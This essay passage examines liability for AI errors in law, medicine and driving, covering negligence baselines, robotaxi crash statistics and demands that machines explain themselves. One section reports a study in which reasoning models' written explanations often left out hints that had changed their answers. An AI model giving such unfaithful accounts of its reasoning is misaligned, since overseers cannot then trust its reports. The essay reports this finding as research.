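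A lawyer cannot satisfy these duties by buying a more expensive tool. The same library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that research systems built to look up real legal sources still hallucinate 17 to 33% of the time.

Medical regulators take a similar view. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that physicians who use AI remain responsible for the care they give. In Britain, the surveyors' professional body has already issued guidance on AI, and Mishcon de Reya expects such guidance to shape how courts judge negligence.

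The rule suits legal citations well. A lawyer can look up a case in a couple of minutes without knowing anything about AI, so confirming whether all 60 cases in the Flycatcher brief existed would have taken about two hours. A radiologist can check a "clear" result only by reading the scan again. The software saves her hospital very little if she does this properly every time, but if she doesn't, she puts her name to results she hasn't verified.

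### The nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

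One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, and much of the public blame went to them. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height, and they suddenly had to do so with unreliable speed readings.

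Suppose a hospital asks a radiologist to approve 100 software reports an hour. She has 36 seconds for each, and experiments on people who supervise reliable machines suggest that she would miss many errors even with more time. If a report she signed missed a patient's tumour, the patient's lawyer and the licensing body will both examine her conduct first, though she neither chose the software nor set the pace.

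English law deals with part of this, because the hospital that employs her pays the compensation. The taskforce's flexible standard would also let a court take the 36 seconds into account. Courts and regulators could still treat "oversight" as something she either did or failed to do, without asking whether anyone could have done it in that time. The force of Elish's objection depends on how much control the person had, so it has none for the Flycatcher lawyer, who chose the tools, controlled the brief and had repeated warnings from the judge.

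### Errors that the user cannot foresee

Selbst's objection would apply even to a radiologist with plenty of time. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen and avoided, and he argues that the user of an opaque system often cannot foresee its particular errors.

Suppose software reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. It finds 97 of the tumours and raises no false alarms, so its output is "clear" 9,903 times. Three of those results are wrong, and they look exactly like the other 9,900. The radiologist knows roughly how many errors to expect but not which scans they are in.

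She could read all 9,903 again. At two minutes each, that would take about 330 hours, and at £100 an hour the hospital would spend £33,000 to look for three tumours. Learned Hand's test weighs that cost against the harm of three people losing a year of treatment for lung cancer, and by that test the hospital might well be negligent not to do it. So the law can require a precaution even when nobody can foresee which patient will need it.

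But the precaution only helps if a second look would reveal the error, as it would in our case, where anyone who looked could see the tumour. Selbst's argument is much stronger for tools that find patterns people cannot see, such as a system that predicts heart disease from a scan that looks normal to every cardiologist. Reading the scan again would not help the doctor check the prediction. She could only follow it or ignore it, and a court would have trouble calling either choice careless.

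He adds that people have limited attention, that AI brings software security flaws into decisions that never used to involve software, and that a system's errors may affect some groups of patients more than others. An individual doctor can do little about these problems, but her hospital can do more. Before it starts using a scan reader, it can run the software on a few hundred old scans with known diagnoses and see which tumours it misses. If the software often misses small tumours in the upper lung, the hospital can send those patients' scans to a radiologist as well. This is a reason to hold the organisation responsible for how it chose and set up the system, and to be slower to blame the individual who used it.

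### Moving the cost onto users

AI companies have an interest in the view that users are responsible, and their contracts reflect it. Standard terms often make business customers "solely responsible" for checking the output and for how they use it. Whittaker reports that the taskforce sees contract as the main way to divide liability among the companies that supply and use an AI system, and thinks they are free to divide it as they see fit. He adds that negotiations in practice are a different issue. A large hospital may be able to insist that the developer cover its losses, but a two-person law firm will accept the standard terms.

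Suppose the hospital pays the patient £400,000 because the developer trained the scan reader carelessly. The contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees, or £50,000. If a court upholds the limit, the hospital bears the other £350,000, although only the developer can retrain the system. The contract does not bind the patient, who could sue the developer directly, but he would have to prove that the developer was careless.

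A business harmed by an AI tool it uses may not recover its full loss. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a court could reduce the damages if the user ignored the supplier's warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared. The taskforce still considers the developer of a narrow application, which would include a scan reader, likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Makers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability.

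A bill in the US Congress would go much further. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would shield AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models and explain the models' known limitations. The shield would not cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

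Better documentation would help hospitals choose systems more carefully, and a professional who knows a tool's weak points has less excuse for ignoring them. But the bill would make Selbst's problem worse. If a doctor reasonably relied on a system whose error she could not have detected, she would not be negligent. Her patient could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence either, so he might get no compensation. As with Pasquale's rule, developers would gain by keeping a professional in the process, whether or not she could do anything useful.

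Supporters of user liability reply that nobody forces professionals to rely on AI, and that clients pay them for their judgement. A lawyer who charges for a brief has in effect promised that somebody competent has read it. This is a good argument for holding a self-employed lawyer liable, since he picked the tool and kept the fee. But an employed radiologist may have had no say in which software she uses. Her hospital chose it and saves money by using it. If liability goes with choice and reward, the hospital should answer for most of what the software misses. Compensation can follow that principle, but professional discipline cannot, because a medical board can take away the radiologist's licence and has no equivalent power over the manager who bought the software.

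## How a machine's errors are compared with a professional's

A hospital that has to pay for its software's errors will want to know whether radiologists would have made fewer. Courts and regulators ask similar questions, and the usual answer is a pair of error rates. A sales brochure might claim that the software misses 2% of lung tumours while radiologists miss 4%. Whether these rates show that the software reads scans better depends on how they were measured.

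### When two errors are comparable

A comparison of software with radiologists is fair if both do the same task on the same cases with the same information, and if their errors are about equally serious. Few real comparisons meet all these conditions.

The software's task is often narrower than the professional's. A radiologist who checks a chest scan for tumours should also notice a broken rib or an enlarged heart. Overlooking the rib counts as an error for her, but not for software designed to detect only tumours.

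The mix of cases can reverse a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital gives the software mostly easy scans and leaves more of the hard ones to its radiologists:

| Reader | Easy tumours missed | Hard tumours missed | All tumours missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 25 of 500 (5%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Software | 72 of 900 (8%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 112 of 1,000 (11%) |

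The software is worse at both kinds of tumour, yet its overall miss rate is little more than half the radiologists'.

Information is harder to equalise, because what the machine and the professional should each be given depends on the purpose of the comparison. Showing an AI system and a radiologist the same single image tests their skill at reading images. But in practice the radiologist would also look up the patient's earlier scans, so a hospital choosing between the two should let each use whatever information it would have on an ordinary working day.

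Severity is the hardest feature to match when comparing errors. American operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to the federal government, and Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared those reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Counting tows makes the automated vehicles' crashes look worse than they were, because operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Tow trucks took away only the automated vehicle in 791 of these crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159.

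Empty cars make driverless vehicles look safer by comparison, because about half of those that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28% of driverless-car crashes and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44% for driverless cars carrying a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap. This correction is imperfect, since a car carrying a passenger may take different routes, at different times and speeds, from one returning to its depot.

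Sometimes people have only a count of errors, not a rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against comparing systems by the number of crashes in the federal reports, because a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. Most operators don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

### What an average can hide

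Even if the brochure's figures are accurate and the comparison was fair, the software could still be dangerous for some patients. If it misses 1% of tumours in 900 patients and 11% in another 100 whose scans came from an older machine, it misses 20 in 1,000 overall, or 2%. Radiologists who miss 4% in both groups do worse on average, but those 100 patients would be much safer with a radiologist.

An average also gives every error the same weight. Missing a faint shadow that half the profession would miss counts the same as missing a mass the size of a fist. People who hear about the second kind of miss tend to doubt the whole system, with some reason, because an error no competent person would make suggests that the software isn't doing what they thought.

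In 2023, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, probably making the injuries worse. A competent driver who knew that somebody was under the car would not have driven on. The accident is a single entry in a table of crashes, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) names it as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down the programmes involved. The other was an Uber test car's fatal collision with a pedestrian in 2018.

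Publishing separate rates for different groups and kinds of error would help, but someone has to guess which groups matter, and rates for smaller groups are less reliable. If only 100 patients were examined with older scanners, a couple of extra misses would noticeably change the rate for that group.

### Diamantis's rule

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would judge whether an AI system is negligent by how often it causes injury. He thinks that comparing AI with reasonable people would set too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform humans at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible, because there are too few systems. He would therefore compare each system with all the people and machines that do the same task, and consider it negligent if it causes injury more often than that combined group.

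Suppose people and machines together drive 100 million miles. People have 4 crashes per million miles and existing machines have 2. A new company's cars have 3.

| | When machines are rare | When machines are common |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 90 million miles, 360 crashes | 20 million miles, 80 crashes |
| Machine driving | 10 million miles, 20 crashes | 80 million miles, 160 crashes |
| Combined baseline | 380 ÷ 100 = 3.8 per million | 240 ÷ 100 = 2.4 per million |
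| Newcomer at 3.0 per million | Passes | Fails |

The newcomer's cars are unchanged in the right-hand column, but they are now negligent because most of the other cars on the road are driven by machines. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, since the standard rises as AI improves and spreads. He also claims that the rule works when there are hardly any comparable systems, and that it encourages companies to release all the systems that make people safer overall, and no others.

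The claim about encouraging the right releases is only partly true. In the right-hand column, a newcomer whose cars replace human drivers would still prevent one crash per million miles, but the rule would make it pay for every injury its cars cause, which might keep them off the road. Whether the newcomer makes people safer depends on whose miles its cars replace, and the baseline doesn't measure that.

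The rule also makes liability jump abruptly at the baseline. With a baseline of 3.8 crashes per million miles, a company whose cars drive 10 million miles and have 37 crashes owes nothing, while one with 39 crashes pays for all 39. Chance alone could easily change either count by six.

Under this rule, victims get nothing from a company whose system causes fewer accidents than the baseline. In a 2024 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis said this would hold even if a company's self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone. Abbott's rule is less favourable to companies, because the court would still judge the particular act. In the earlier example of software that missed 20 tumours, 8 patients were compensated under Abbott's rule, but none would be under Diamantis's, because the software misses fewer tumours than radiologists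 do.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan cites Diamantis among the writers who would call a model negligent if it falls below a statistical baseline, but thinks these baselines will often fail.

Comparing a model's errors with a professional's can be circular. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, and a patient injured by one of its wrong diagnoses sues the developer. A court that compares the model's error rate with the doctors' is mostly comparing the model with itself, so the model will pass.

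In principle, a few independent doctors could still make a poor model fail under Diamantis's rule. Suppose 95% of doctors follow a model that misses 60 cases in 1,000, while the other 5% work unaided and miss only 40. The combined baseline is 59, so the model fails by one case. But in practice no court could distinguish 59 from 60, so a model that misses 50% more cases than an unaided doctor would probably pass.

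A court could use doctors' error rates from before the model arrived. That would avoid comparing the model with doctors who already use it, but the old rates would be a fair comparison for only a few years, until treatments, scanners and patients had changed too much. The court could also look at doctors who still work without the model, but they may have unusual patients or work in poorer hospitals. The best answer is an experiment that keeps an unaided group, as randomised trials of mammography software have done. Hospitals would need to run such trials before everyone adopts the software, because afterwards few doctors may still be skilled at working without it.

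This objection applies less to driving for now, because a robotaxi's miles are separate from a human driver's and people still do nearly all the driving.

Ramakrishnan also argues that general-purpose systems have no natural comparison group. He imagines a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down. He also imagines a user asking a coding agent to build a replacement for TikTok, and the new site turning out to contain illicit pornography that the model generated. Nobody has a human error rate for either job. Comparing the agent with other agents would require deciding whether to include every agent or only those with the same design, and whether to include agents that have more computing power or do different work. If another company has added software that lets the model use tools, someone would also have to decide whether that company's work counts towards the model's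 record.

He accepts that baselines help more with narrow models, and radiologists are the obvious comparison group for a model that reads scans. For a general-purpose model, a court might choose a group for each task and compare a chatbot's advice on drug doses with a pharmacist's. That seems workable for common questions, but the court would still need to know how often people ask them and how often the answers hurt someone. Only the developer is likely to have even part of that information. No baseline seems sensible for the burning house.

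Ramakrishnan's remaining objection is that a model may produce a diagnosis with no intelligible reasoning behind it. He considers calling that negligent "practically fraught at best and conceptually incoherent at worst". But he thinks it can make sense to call a model careless if it weighed a risk badly, for instance when it gives dangerous information to a user who seems suicidal.

This objection poses little problem for Diamantis, who counts injuries regardless of how the system reached its output. Neither does one of Ramakrishnan's examples, in which a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the chatbot invented the answer, it resembles a careless professional. If it copied the answer from a faulty database that its developer supplied, the chatbot arguably behaved reasonably and the developer did not. This difference is a serious problem for anyone judging the chatbot's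 conduct, but a rate test counts both answers as errors.

### Whether a good record is a defence

A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient is negligent even if she has the best record in the country. A court has to judge the particular act, as with the slides in *Penney*, rather than the rest of her career.

Averages also include a lot of careless behaviour. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) quotes his remark that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, "but strictly it is never its measure". The paper contrasts Gregory Keating's view that reasonableness expresses a norm of the community with the view that it describes what people actually do.

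Diamantis's baseline is an average of actual conduct, including that of drunk drivers. If careful drivers have 2.5 crashes per million miles, the newcomer at 3.0 is worse than they are and would fail Britain's "careful and competent" standard, but it passes Diamantis's test comfortably while machines are rare. A company could also pass his test while refusing a cheap repair that would prevent half of its remaining crashes, though it would then fail Hand's own cost-benefit test.

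Defenders of a rate test can reply that the relevant human decision was to release the software, since the software doesn't decide on each scan whether to take care. They can argue that its error rate is good evidence of whether releasing it was reasonable, and that an insurance fund could pay people harmed by systems that pass the test.

The reply about release is convincing, and it suggests a better use for the rule. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system on the road needs an error rate, because its decision covers thousands of future cases. A court hearing one injured patient's case also has the scan, and it would be strange to ignore it. Even when judging the release, the court should ask what the developer could have fixed, since a system can beat the average and still contain a fault its developer knew about.

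### Robotaxis and human drivers

The largest set of real comparisons comes from driving, and Waymo, the company with the most data, publishes its own comparisons. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
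| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo takes the human figures from police records for the same areas and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

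Some Waymo cars drive with nobody inside, which probably explains some of the difference in injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when a car is empty, and that the airbag figures show a similar reduction. That is a good reply, but it doesn't establish how large the injury reduction would be if every car carried a passenger.

The overall figure combines types of crash with very different results. At human crash rates, Waymo would have expected 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and it had 15. It would have expected 169 rear-end injury crashes, and it had 88, or 48% fewer.

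Waymo acknowledges several limits to its comparison. It has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, and it cannot adjust for the time of day. It generally pools the miles from every version of its software, so a dangerous update could be hard to spot. The figures cover only surface streets, not the freeway construction zones where its cars had problems before California's ban.

The human figures also include impaired and distracted drivers. Waymo has tested its system against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. British developers may have the same difficulty if they have to compare their vehicles with sober, attentive drivers.

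The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human at the controls or weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. After they also excluded two incidents with unusable descriptions, 736 remained.

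Many of these crashes were too minor for an ordinary driver to report. So the three researchers read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They ignored the cars' expensive sensors and the company names on their sides. With at least two of them required to agree, they judged that 22% of the crashes were reportable or possibly reportable.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The difference varied a lot by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

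The study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Jang's results give a reason to be wary of such descriptions. An AI model that read them to work out which vehicle had hit the other identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other. Human readers may do better. But even if the IIHS researchers had overlooked half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the corrected rate of 2.56 would still be 37% below the human rate.

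Both studies suggest that driverless cars seldom run into the vehicle in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars did this 91% less often than human drivers and were hit from behind 40% less often. Jang covered every company that files reports and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path also each make up a relatively small share of driverless cars' crashes. That study compares only the mix of crashes, so it can't show how often any company's cars crash. The AI model that sorted the crashes was right in about 74% of the cases Jang could check, though the single-vehicle result held after a correction for the model's mistakes.

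Diamantis's rule would be easy for a robotaxi company to meet at these rates. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years, so adding Waymo's 50 million leaves the baseline at 4.06. A competitor that crashed three times as often as Waymo would have a rate of 3.84 and would pass.

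## Whether machines are judged by a double standard

A robotaxi company whose cars crashed only slightly less often than human drivers would pass Diamantis's test, but many people would want its cars to do much better. People also seem to expect an explanation from a machine where they would take a doctor's word. Critics call this a double standard because they think people have no good reason to ask more of a machine than of a human who does the same work.

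### The demand for an explanation

Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. According to Young (2022), the research team thinks people wrongly believe that they understand how other humans decide. Similarly, in 2018 a House of Lords committee opposed using any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant delaying neural networks for some purposes. However, Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the British government thought its principles did not need a separate one on explainability.

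*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that the Lords committee and others hold machines to a standard that humans don't meet. People can give reasons for what they did, but those reasons don't reveal the mental process behind the decision. A loan officer may turn down an applicant because he is unshaven, yet honestly believe the reason was the applicant's income. Judges have to give reasons, but if a trial judge finds a witness unconvincing, an appeal court will rarely examine the basis for that impression.

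People accept explanations of each other's behaviour that cite beliefs and aims. For example, "Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had overspent the week before and is saving for a home" is a good explanation, although it leaves out everything that happened in her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance". He distinguished it from the "design stance", which explains how a thing's parts work together, and the "physical stance", which explains what its matter is doing.

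Zerilli and colleagues would ask a machine for much the same kind of account as they would a human, covering which factors counted and what would have changed the result. An insurer's program could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest cover if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. An engineer's description of the program's internal settings would be longer and less useful to her. They want more transparency when more is at stake, whether a human or a machine is deciding.

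Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if humans are just as opaque as AI, it doesn't follow that we should stop worrying or that wanting more from AI is a mistake. A patient who can't get a proper answer from either the radiologists or the software has grounds to complain about both, and the software may be easier to improve.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

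Some medical ethicists think doctors should care less about explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Confident explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, and gave them up only after clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should judge a system that reads scans by how often it is right. If the hospital picks a less accurate system because somebody can explain how it works, it will miss tumours that the more accurate one would have found.

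That argument is persuasive about whether a system works on average, but a hospital also needs to know when it will fail. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk of dying than others, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. The network was more accurate than the alternatives, but using it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A trial might have exposed the same flaw, but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home.

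The comparison with drugs also depends on what the software is for. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, as the scan reader in our case did, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

### Why one might ask more of a machine

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard with two arguments. The first draws on the crash of Lion Air flight 610, which killed 189 people. A stability program on the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle. The sensor malfunctioned, and the program pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the program "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is true in its way, but to help prevent another crash, an investigator has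 to know that the design let one faulty sensor bring down an airliner.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can matter for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear uncontrollably, the disorder explains the swearing better than any wish to insult. But engineers can usually inspect and alter a program far more easily than doctors can a brain. People are therefore more responsible for what their algorithms do than for what other people do, and should by default demand more transparency from algorithms. In a footnote, they add that humans have a right to privacy, which machines lack. A hospital would intrude on a radiologist by recording her every glance and hesitation, but it can log every step of a program without wronging the program.

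Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that some systems don't have the kind of reasons people give. An image-reading network may depend on a combination of pixel values that people have no word for. Nobody could then truthfully explain its output by saying "it mistook the shadow for a blood vessel". Engineers can build a simpler program that imitates the network and explain that program, but they can't verify that it captures what the network was doing. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people must explain the system's design instead.

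The first argument seems stronger than the second. Reading a list of the network's layers and settings would not help the patient understand why the software missed his tumour. More ordinary design facts would help, such as how many small tumours the training scans contained and whether anyone tested the system on more small tumours.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Chatbots can write out their reasoning in plain English, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the translation problem, because the written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.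 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Both models are old by now, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but they are a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as a record of how a model reached its answer.

People, too, can fail to mention what influenced their choices. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason.

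The two experiments used different tasks, so they can't establish whether people or models give more honest reasons. They do show that models are easier to test. Anyone with access to a model can run the same question with and without the hint, as often as they like, and see whether the hint changes the answer. Nobody can do that with a radiologist, who will remember the case or at least suspect that something went wrong with it. So it is reasonable to ask developers to test their systems' explanations, even though no one asks medical schools to do the same for their graduates.

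### What each person needs to know

If the software reports only "clear", a court cannot tell whether it failed to detect the shadow or detected it but gave it a low score. A record of the areas the software rated as suspicious, with their scores, could show which happened. Suppose the software gave the shadow a score of 0.3, and the hospital recalled patients only at 0.5 or above. The judge would then know that the software had detected something and that the result was "clear" because the score fell below the hospital's cut-off.

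If the patient claims that the developer was careless, the judge also needs the training records and test results. That is more than a court would ask of a radiologist, but it isn't really a double standard, because the claim is about a company's conduct. A court would also look at staffing and training records if the patient accused a laboratory of carelessness.

The patient wants to know why the hospital sent him home instead of calling him back. He can learn most of that from the score and the cut-off, a form of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues would approve of. He also learns from them that a person chose the cut-off, so he knows whom to ask next. He has little need to know how the network works internally. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that, for AI in general, opening up an algorithm is not the best way to make decisions fair or to let people contest them.

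A colleague of the radiologist, by contrast, needs to know when to be suspicious next time. She learns something useful if the radiologist says, "I found one nodule and stopped looking." An explanation of a single miss by the software teaches her much less. She would learn more from a list of fifty misses, because she might notice that most were small tumours in the upper lung. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most, could even mislead her if it came from a model that imitated the system inaccurately.

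### Who gets the blame

Experiments on blame and trust seem at first to contradict one another. In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

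Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) cite that work in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, and they expected participants in their own experiments to judge machines more harshly than people too. They described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each either a person or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian, and participants rated how much each driver, and the company behind any machine, was to blame for the death or had caused it.

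In one version, the main driver was steering safely, and the backup wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whoever had made the mistake, and their average ratings did not differ significantly between a person (53) and a machine (50).

In the other version the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault. Now participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study and at least 13 in the second. The blame that fell on the machine and its maker depended heavily on whether there was a human in the car to share it. These are the averages from the second study:

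| Who was driving | Blame for the machine and its maker |
|---|---|
| The machine alone | 75.6 |
| The machine, with a human as backup | 59.5 |
| A human, with the machine as backup | 48.5 |

Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference. But the difference disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Perhaps people judge a hard choice differently from a simple failure to brake.

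A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 followed the pattern of the second version. Neither the driver nor the car's Autopilot system braked for a white lorry against a bright sky. Rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but Awad and colleagues say there was no evidence for them.

Experiments with mock jurors have measured how people judge doctors who use AI, rather than how they judge the AI itself. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor either followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who rejected the advice more harshly than those who followed it. But when it recommended unusual treatment,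 rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not protect the doctor. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

Those stories were about treatment. Reading a scan is different because there is usually a right answer. Patients may be at least as hard on a radiologist who overrules the software. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* describes an experiment in which American adults imagined having a lung scan that a radiologist and an AI read differently. It predicts that people with a higher risk of lung cancer would find it especially hard to accept a radiologist who saw less cause for concern than the AI did. That prediction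 still needs to be tested on real patients.

### What the British public asked for

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) provides the fullest evidence on what standard people would set in advance. Researchers held six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle, half with drivers and half with non-drivers. The 84 participants discussed road safety, questioned an expert on automated vehicles and worked through example traffic situations.

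The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to humans and machines rose from 55% to 89%. Most participants thus appeared to reject a double standard, but they accepted the benchmark only if it meant driving better than the average driver, and many also expected the vehicles to do things that no human can, such as look in every direction at once.

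Participants were also strict about individual accidents. When the researchers showed them one, they rarely found any excuse for it and thought that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Some rural drivers wanted automated vehicles to "make no mistakes", but admitted that this might be impossible on roads shared with people. One non-driver in Leicester disagreed, arguing that nobody would ban all human drivers because of one accident and that automated cars deserved the same chance.

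At the end, participants chose the kind of evidence about the car that they would trust most. Independent certification came first, chosen by 35 of the 84, followed by real-world safety results with 16. Only 6 chose clear explanations of how the system works.

The workshop participants were not a representative sample, and the organisers had taught them a good deal before asking for their final views. Most of the public know less about the risks of ordinary driving. DG Cities, which helped run the workshops, reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 92% of a British sample underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. People who think human drivers do so little harm will naturally expect a machine to be nearly perfect.

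### Why the findings differ

The participants in Dietvorst's research were deciding what to rely on next. It can be sensible to stop trusting a program after one mistake, because every copy may repeat it, while a person may learn from a mistake. But it is not sensible to abandon the program for a person who makes more mistakes, as many of the participants did.

Awad's participants divided blame after a death. With a human in the car, they had someone familiar to hold responsible, so they blamed the machine less. Jurors in the medical experiments judged only a doctor. They may have seen the AI's advice as proof that a better decision had been available, which counts against a doctor who ignored it. The workshops took place before anybody had been hurt, so participants could ask for as much safety as they liked.

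If the same tendencies hold for the missed tumour, people would turn against the software when it had read the scan alone. If a radiologist had signed the report, they would shift some of the blame from the software and its developer to her. They would probably judge her most harshly if the software had flagged the tumour and she had overruled it.

The shift of blame onto the human is hard to justify. Both drivers failed to prevent the same death, and participants thought them equally competent. The ratings for the machine included the company that made it, and people can blame a company, so the idea that only a person can truly be blamed doesn't justify the shift. Awad and colleagues worry that the shift will make juries too lenient with manufacturers, and suggest that national safety rules may have to compensate. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let jurors infer a developer's carelessness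 from an obvious failure, but jurors might still prefer to blame the person in the driving seat.

### Whether machines should face a higher bar

Insisting on near-perfection can lead to avoidable deaths and injuries. Suppose a regulator had refused to let Waymo operate without a human driver until its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than people. The company's own figures show a reduction of 82%, so the cars would still not be allowed to drive themselves. If people had driven the same 271.3 million miles, they would have had about 840 more injury crashes (3.77 minus 0.67 per million miles, multiplied by 271.3). Even if the true difference is only half as large, the delay would have led to about 420 extra injury crashes.

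Zerilli and colleagues oppose a double standard for explanations, but they think a double standard for accuracy would probably be fair if AI became much better than people. They ask why anyone would adopt a machine that was no more accurate or fair than a human. One reason is that a human may not be available. Software that reads scans as well as an average radiologist would be a great improvement for a clinic that has no radiologist, and a rule that demanded twice the accuracy would leave the clinic's patients with neither.

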